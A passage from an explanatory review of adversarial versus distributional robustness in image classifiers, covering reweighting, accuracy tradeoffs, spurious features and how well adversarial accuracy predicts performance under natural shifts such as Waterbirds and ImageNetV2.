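| Distributional with reweighting | 51.95% | 48.58% | 83.34% |

Distributional training lost 6.6 points after its peak, compared with 7.8 for pointwise training. At their peaks the two differed by 0.3 points, about the same as the variation between runs. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255, pointwise training scored slightly higher, 65.18% against 64.92%.

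Liu and colleagues propose the reweighting in the last row as a remedy. The adversary first moves the images within a Wasserstein ball and then changes how much each one counts, within a limit set by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so that the altered images with the highest loss have more influence on training. Reweighting halved the drop after the peak, but its best accuracy was lower than that of plain distributional training, so a developer who can stop training at the right moment would do better without it. Stronger reweighting also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 84.8% with none to 80.4% at twice the default strength.

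Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reweighted training loss is an upper bound on the true risk. The theorem gives no guarantee for CIFAR-10, because with 50,000 images and their default settings it would require that fewer than about 900 balls, each with a radius of four brightness steps, cover every possible image. The evidence that reweighting helps therefore comes from the experiments, which used only pointwise attacks and so do not show whether W_2 accuracy also declines late in training.

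### The cost in ordinary accuracy

All five networks in the 2025 fine-tuning study lost between 1.0 and 3.6 points of ordinary accuracy. Limited data or imperfect training could explain this, but some loss may be unavoidable however much data there is. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* examines that possibility by assuming unlimited data and computing power. For linear regression under W_2, it finds the best combinations of ordinary and distributional risk by minimising weighted sums of the two.

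A case with one input shows where the conflict comes from. Let the label be x plus noise, where x and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the predictor be f(x) = wx. The ordinary risk is 1 + (1 − w)², and the distributional risk is

(√(1 + (1 − w)²) + ρw)² for w ≥ 0

Ordinary risk is lowest at w = 1. With ρ = 0.5, distributional risk is lowest at w ≈ 0.42, because the adversary can't raise the loss as much when the predictor is flatter.

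| Weight w | Ordinary risk | Distributional risk at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.87 |

No amount of data removes this conflict, but it is negligible for small shifts. At ρ = 0.05, the best possible reduction in distributional risk is about 0.003. This is consistent with the result of Bartl and colleagues that retraining gives no first-order gain. Without noise, the conflict disappears for every ρ below 1, because w = 1 then minimises both risks.

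Minimizing ordinary error and minimizing W_2 error do not always conflict in classification either. For two Gaussian classes, the same paper finds that one linear classifier can do both if moves are measured in the l2 norm. In other norms, the two goals can conflict. The fine-tuned networks faced l∞ changes and had limited data, and either could explain their loss of ordinary accuracy.

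## Does either measure predict performance under natural shifts?

In all the tests so far, a researcher or a search program constructed the shift. A natural shift comes from a change in the world, such as a new camera, hospital or mix of patients. Natural shifts can fall outside both kinds of ball, though developers often cite adversarial accuracy as evidence that a predictor will cope with them.

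One reason is that a harmless change can be large in pixel terms. If a camera moves one pixel to the left, some pixels at the edge of a printed letter turn from black to white. That is an l∞ change of 1, about 32 times the usual radius of 8/255, but people can still read the letter.

A shift can also change how common each kind of input is without altering any input, or it can break a correlation that the predictor relied on. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites pneumonia detectors that relied on marks specific to one hospital's X-rays and did poorly at other hospitals. Such a mark is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

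### A subgroup that grows from 5% to 50%

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 2% of majority inputs and 40% of inputs from a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population. Its error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. If the subgroup's share rises to 50%, the error rate rises to 21%. This shift perturbs no input and leaves the local sensitivity at every input unchanged.

The Wasserstein distance of this shift depends on how far apart the groups are. If the subgroup's share rises equally within each label, label-preserving transport allows the shift. If every majority input is also a distance D from every subgroup input with the same label, a transport plan must move 45% of the mass a distance D. The table uses D = 0.5 in the l∞ norm, which is plausible if the groups have different backgrounds.

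| Order p | Distance of the shift | With D = 0.5 | As a multiple of 8/255 | Largest subgroup share within a budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45D | 0.225 | 7 | 11.3% |
| 2 | 0.67D | 0.335 | 11 | 5.4% |
| ∞ | D | 0.5 | 16 | 5% |

A bound on distributional risk at radius 8/255 therefore doesn't cover this shift for any Wasserstein order. A bound at a W_2 radius of 0.335 would cover it, but that radius is about eleven times as large, and the strongest networks in the previous section fell to about 43% accuracy at 8/255, so the bound would be close to useless.

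The situation is different if the groups lie close together. Suppose the subgroup's images are majority images that a second scanner has darkened by five brightness steps. Every mix of the two groups then lies within 5/255 of the original population, so the adversarial error rate at 8/255 is an upper bound on the error rate for each mix. A test at that radius would also reveal the problem in advance, because if 40% of the darkened images cause errors, the majority's adversarial error rate must be at least 40%.

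The change in risk depends only on the two error rates and the two shares, not on pixel distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new population from the old one is 0.83 whatever D is, so it is a more natural measure than transport for pure reweighting. A developer who knows the groups can do better by measuring the error rate in each, since the highest rate, 40% in this example, is an upper bound on the risk for any mix of the groups.

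Group DRO trains a predictor to minimise the highest average loss among known groups. Researchers often test such training on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of training birds but only half of test birds appear on a matching background (water birds on water, land birds on land). *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists Group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds as 93.5% on average and 91.4% on the worst group. Group DRO requires someone to label the groups, and the rare ones can be tiny. The smallest Waterbirds group, water birds on land, has only 56 training images, according to *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025).

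### How adversarial training can increase reliance on the background

Moayeri and colleagues argued in 2022 that adversarial training can encourage a model to rely on spurious features. The opposite might be expected, since many researchers blamed adversarial examples on those features.

Their theory concerns linear regression. In a simplified case, a core feature determines the label, and a spurious feature is an exact copy of it in the training data. A predictor that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature and one that puts ½ on each feature both fit the data perfectly. Against an l2 perturbation of size ε, the first has a sensitivity of ε and the second only 0.71ε, because the adversary has to split the perturbation between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second predictor, which fails when the spurious feature no longer matches the core one.

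Under the l∞ norm, the adversary can move both features by the full amount at once, so splitting the weight between them doesn't reduce sensitivity. Using the spurious feature reduces sensitivity only if that feature has a larger scale. If it is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on it gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, with a sensitivity of ε/3 instead of ε.

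Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained image networks, ten for l2 and ten for l∞, with ordinary ones. On Waterbirds, they retrained only the last layer. All ten l2 networks and six of the ten l∞ networks had a wider gap in accuracy between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network did. In another test, they replaced each photograph's background with one from either its own class or a random class. Switching from own-class to random-class backgrounds reduced accuracy by 9.7% of its value for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for one trained against large l2 changes.

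A larger comparison suggests a smaller effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of background swap on 11 adversarially trained networks and their ordinary counterparts. The adversarially trained networks lost about 7 points of accuracy on average and the ordinary ones about 6, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did not separate the two norms, so there could still be a strong effect under l2 alone.

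### When perturbation helps and when it harms

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied which conditions determine the direction of the effect. In their model, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A core feature is normally distributed around a mean of +μ₁ when the label is +1 and −μ₁ when it is −1. A spurious feature is distributed around a mean of +μ₂ or −μ₂, and the sign of that mean matches the label in a share ζ of the training cases. With variances of 1, the separability of a feature, or how easily a classifier can read it, is μ₁² for the core feature and μ₂² for the spurious one.

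They replace adversarial training with a process in two stages:

1. Fit the linear classifier with the highest accuracy on the training data.
2. Move every training point by a small amount in the direction that most reduces that classifier's margin, and fit a second classifier to the moved points.

Both classifiers are then tested on unperturbed data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half the time. The l∞ budget is 0.01 and the l2 budget is √2 × 0.01, so that the two perturbations are similar in overall size. The means μ₁ and μ₂ range from 0.5 to 3.

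Perturbation in either norm can lower test accuracy when the spurious correlation is strong and the spurious feature is more separable than the core feature. Perturbation in the l∞ norm can raise accuracy when the correlation is moderate, over a broad range of separabilities, or when the correlation is strong and the core feature is more separable.

Wang and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only as colours on heat maps, so the numbers below come from solving their model for one setting in each regime.

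| ζ | μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | Test accuracy without perturbation | Change with l∞, in points | Change with l2, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 63.0% | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 96.4% | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 60% | 1 | 2 | 83.7% | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The l∞ perturbation weakens each feature's average link to the label by the same 0.01, which is a larger proportion of a weak link than of a strong one, so it discourages use of a weak spurious feature. The l2 perturbation doesn't have this effect because it reduces each link in proportion to the feature's weight. But both perturbations also push relatively more of the majority cases close to the decision boundary, and relying more on the spurious feature moves some of them away from it again. In the first row, this second effect is stronger.

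In these three settings the harm is about 40 times the benefit, but it is still under half a point because the budget is only a hundredth of a standard deviation. Simulations with two-dimensional synthetic data reproduced the regimes, as did standard adversarial training, which changes the perturbation at every step. These results matter because the printed formula for group accuracy after perturbation has a misplaced factor and can give values above 100%. The figures in the table don't use that formula.

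The model is hard to apply to photographs because, as Wang and colleagues concede, separability is difficult to measure in real data. A developer therefore usually can't tell which regime a network is in. Still, the study shows that adversarial training doesn't always reduce robustness to broken correlations.

### Adversarial accuracy depends on the data too

A proxy for performance under natural shifts should at least give similar results on similar data. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that adversarial accuracy may not. They altered whole data sets while keeping the images recognisable, then trained and tested new networks on each version.

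One alteration pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 towards 0 or 1, like turning up the contrast. The accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while their accuracy on unattacked images fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Brightening or darkening the images, as a different camera setting might, also changed accuracy under attack considerably, but the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks hardly changed.

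A theoretical example in the same paper shows why the two accuracies can differ. Images are uniformly random, and the label depends on whether the first pixel is brighter than ½. The perfect rule has an adversarial error rate of 2ε, or 6.3% at ε = 8/255. A one-to-one rearrangement of the images then makes the label depend on whether the average brightness exceeds ½. A perfect rule still exists, but the average of many random pixels is almost always very close to ½, and an l∞ adversary can shift every pixel at once. For images with 3,072 values, the adversarial error rate is at least 92%.

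Ding and colleagues found that neither the distance between classes nor the room for perturbation within the allowed pixel range fully explained their experimental results.

These experiments show that a training method's score on one data set is weak evidence about its score on another. They retrained the network each time, so they don't show what happens to a fixed network in a new hospital. The evidence is more favourable for fixed networks. *RobustBench* (2020) found a clear positive correlation between networks' adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 and their adversarial accuracy on shifted variants of it. But most users care about ordinary accuracy on the shifted images, which this result doesn't cover.

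### What benchmarks have found

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran the first large test of this question in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, some natural and some artificial. More accurate networks tend to do better on every test set, so the researchers defined effective robustness as a network's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy predicted from its score on the original images.

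One natural shift in the study was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks and 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and fog.

Adversarially trained networks did better on sets of nearly identical video frames. This test, which scores each set by its worst frame, is the closest natural counterpart to a small ball around an input. The networks' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary version, because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, at least one adversarially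 trained network was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 5.7 points.

Hesse and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with 326 networks. For each network, they divided its accuracy under attack and its accuracy on five sets of unusual images, such as sketches and silhouettes, by its ordinary accuracy. The two ratios were not significantly correlated (p = 0.15). A smaller pool of networks, similar to one in an earlier study, gave a correlation of 0.69, so the choice of networks can produce a strong correlation that disappears in a wider sample. The correlation was positive among transformers, while among convolutional networks it was negative only for those trained on the smaller version of ImageNet.

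Changes in training can move the two ratios in opposite directions.

| Change | Ratio under attack | Ratio on unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| A modern training recipe with 600 passes | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.31 |
| Training on images paired with text | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

The small gain from adversarial training in the last column is not significant, and only the ratio improved. Average ordinary accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, so accuracy on the unusual images fell from roughly 49% to 47%. Weak attacks may partly explain the second row. AutoAttack, a stronger attack, reduced the average ratio under attack across all the networks from 0.20 to 0.04, although Hesse and colleagues report that nearly all their conclusions stayed the same.

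The measures can also diverge during a single training run. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) followed 231 image networks as they adapted to new tasks. On one data set, accuracy under attack at 1/255 peaked at about 25% after 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy climbed to about 90%. Accuracy on images in unfamiliar styles, such as clip art after training on photographs, rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. A developer who stopped training at the peak of adversarial accuracy would probably have stopped too early to get the best accuracy on unfamiliar styles. However, Li and colleagues measured adversarial accuracy and accuracy on unfamiliar styles on different data sets, so they did not observe this directly.

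Results for mild natural shifts may not hold for severe ones either. *CNS-Bench* (2025) gradually increased the strength of shifts such as snow and cartoon style, and the ranking of networks changed with the strength of some shifts. Snow caused failures gradually, whereas most failures under the cartoon style occurred around one strength.

### Using each measure as a proxy

The case for local sensitivity as a predictor is strongest when the natural change is small in the norm used for the test, as with sensor noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that greater robustness to l2 attacks provably increases robustness to random noise, and the video results suggest a similar benefit for small differences between frames. The same paper acknowledges that the argument fails when the norm doesn't match the changes that occur in practice.

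Ordinary accuracy on the original test set is easier to measure than adversarial accuracy, and it predicted the accuracy of ordinary networks on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that where such a relationship holds, choosing the best network for the shifted data amounts to choosing the best one on the original data. Adversarial accuracy is therefore a useful proxy only if it improves on that prediction, and for ImageNetV2 it did not, across the networks that Taori and colleagues tested.

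The best argument for distributional risk is that if a hospital's new population lies within distance ρ of the old one and each scan keeps its label as it changes, the new risk cannot exceed D_ρ, even if some scans change much more than others. But ρ is hard to estimate, because estimates of the distance between two sets of scans converge slowly in high dimensions. A radius large enough to cover a new background or a new mix of patients also includes attacks that will never occur in any hospital, so the bound can be far above the actual risk.

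A loose bound could still rank predictors correctly, but there is much less evidence on this than for adversarial accuracy. In 2020, Taori and colleagues wanted to include networks trained for distributional robustness in their study but knew of none for ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues measured nine qualities of networks in 2025, but not distributional risk. W_2 accuracy is strongly correlated with pointwise accuracy across networks, so it may well be a similarly weak predictor. Testing this would require running a W_2 attack on the networks in one of these benchmarks and checking whether the results improve on predictions from ordinary accuracy.
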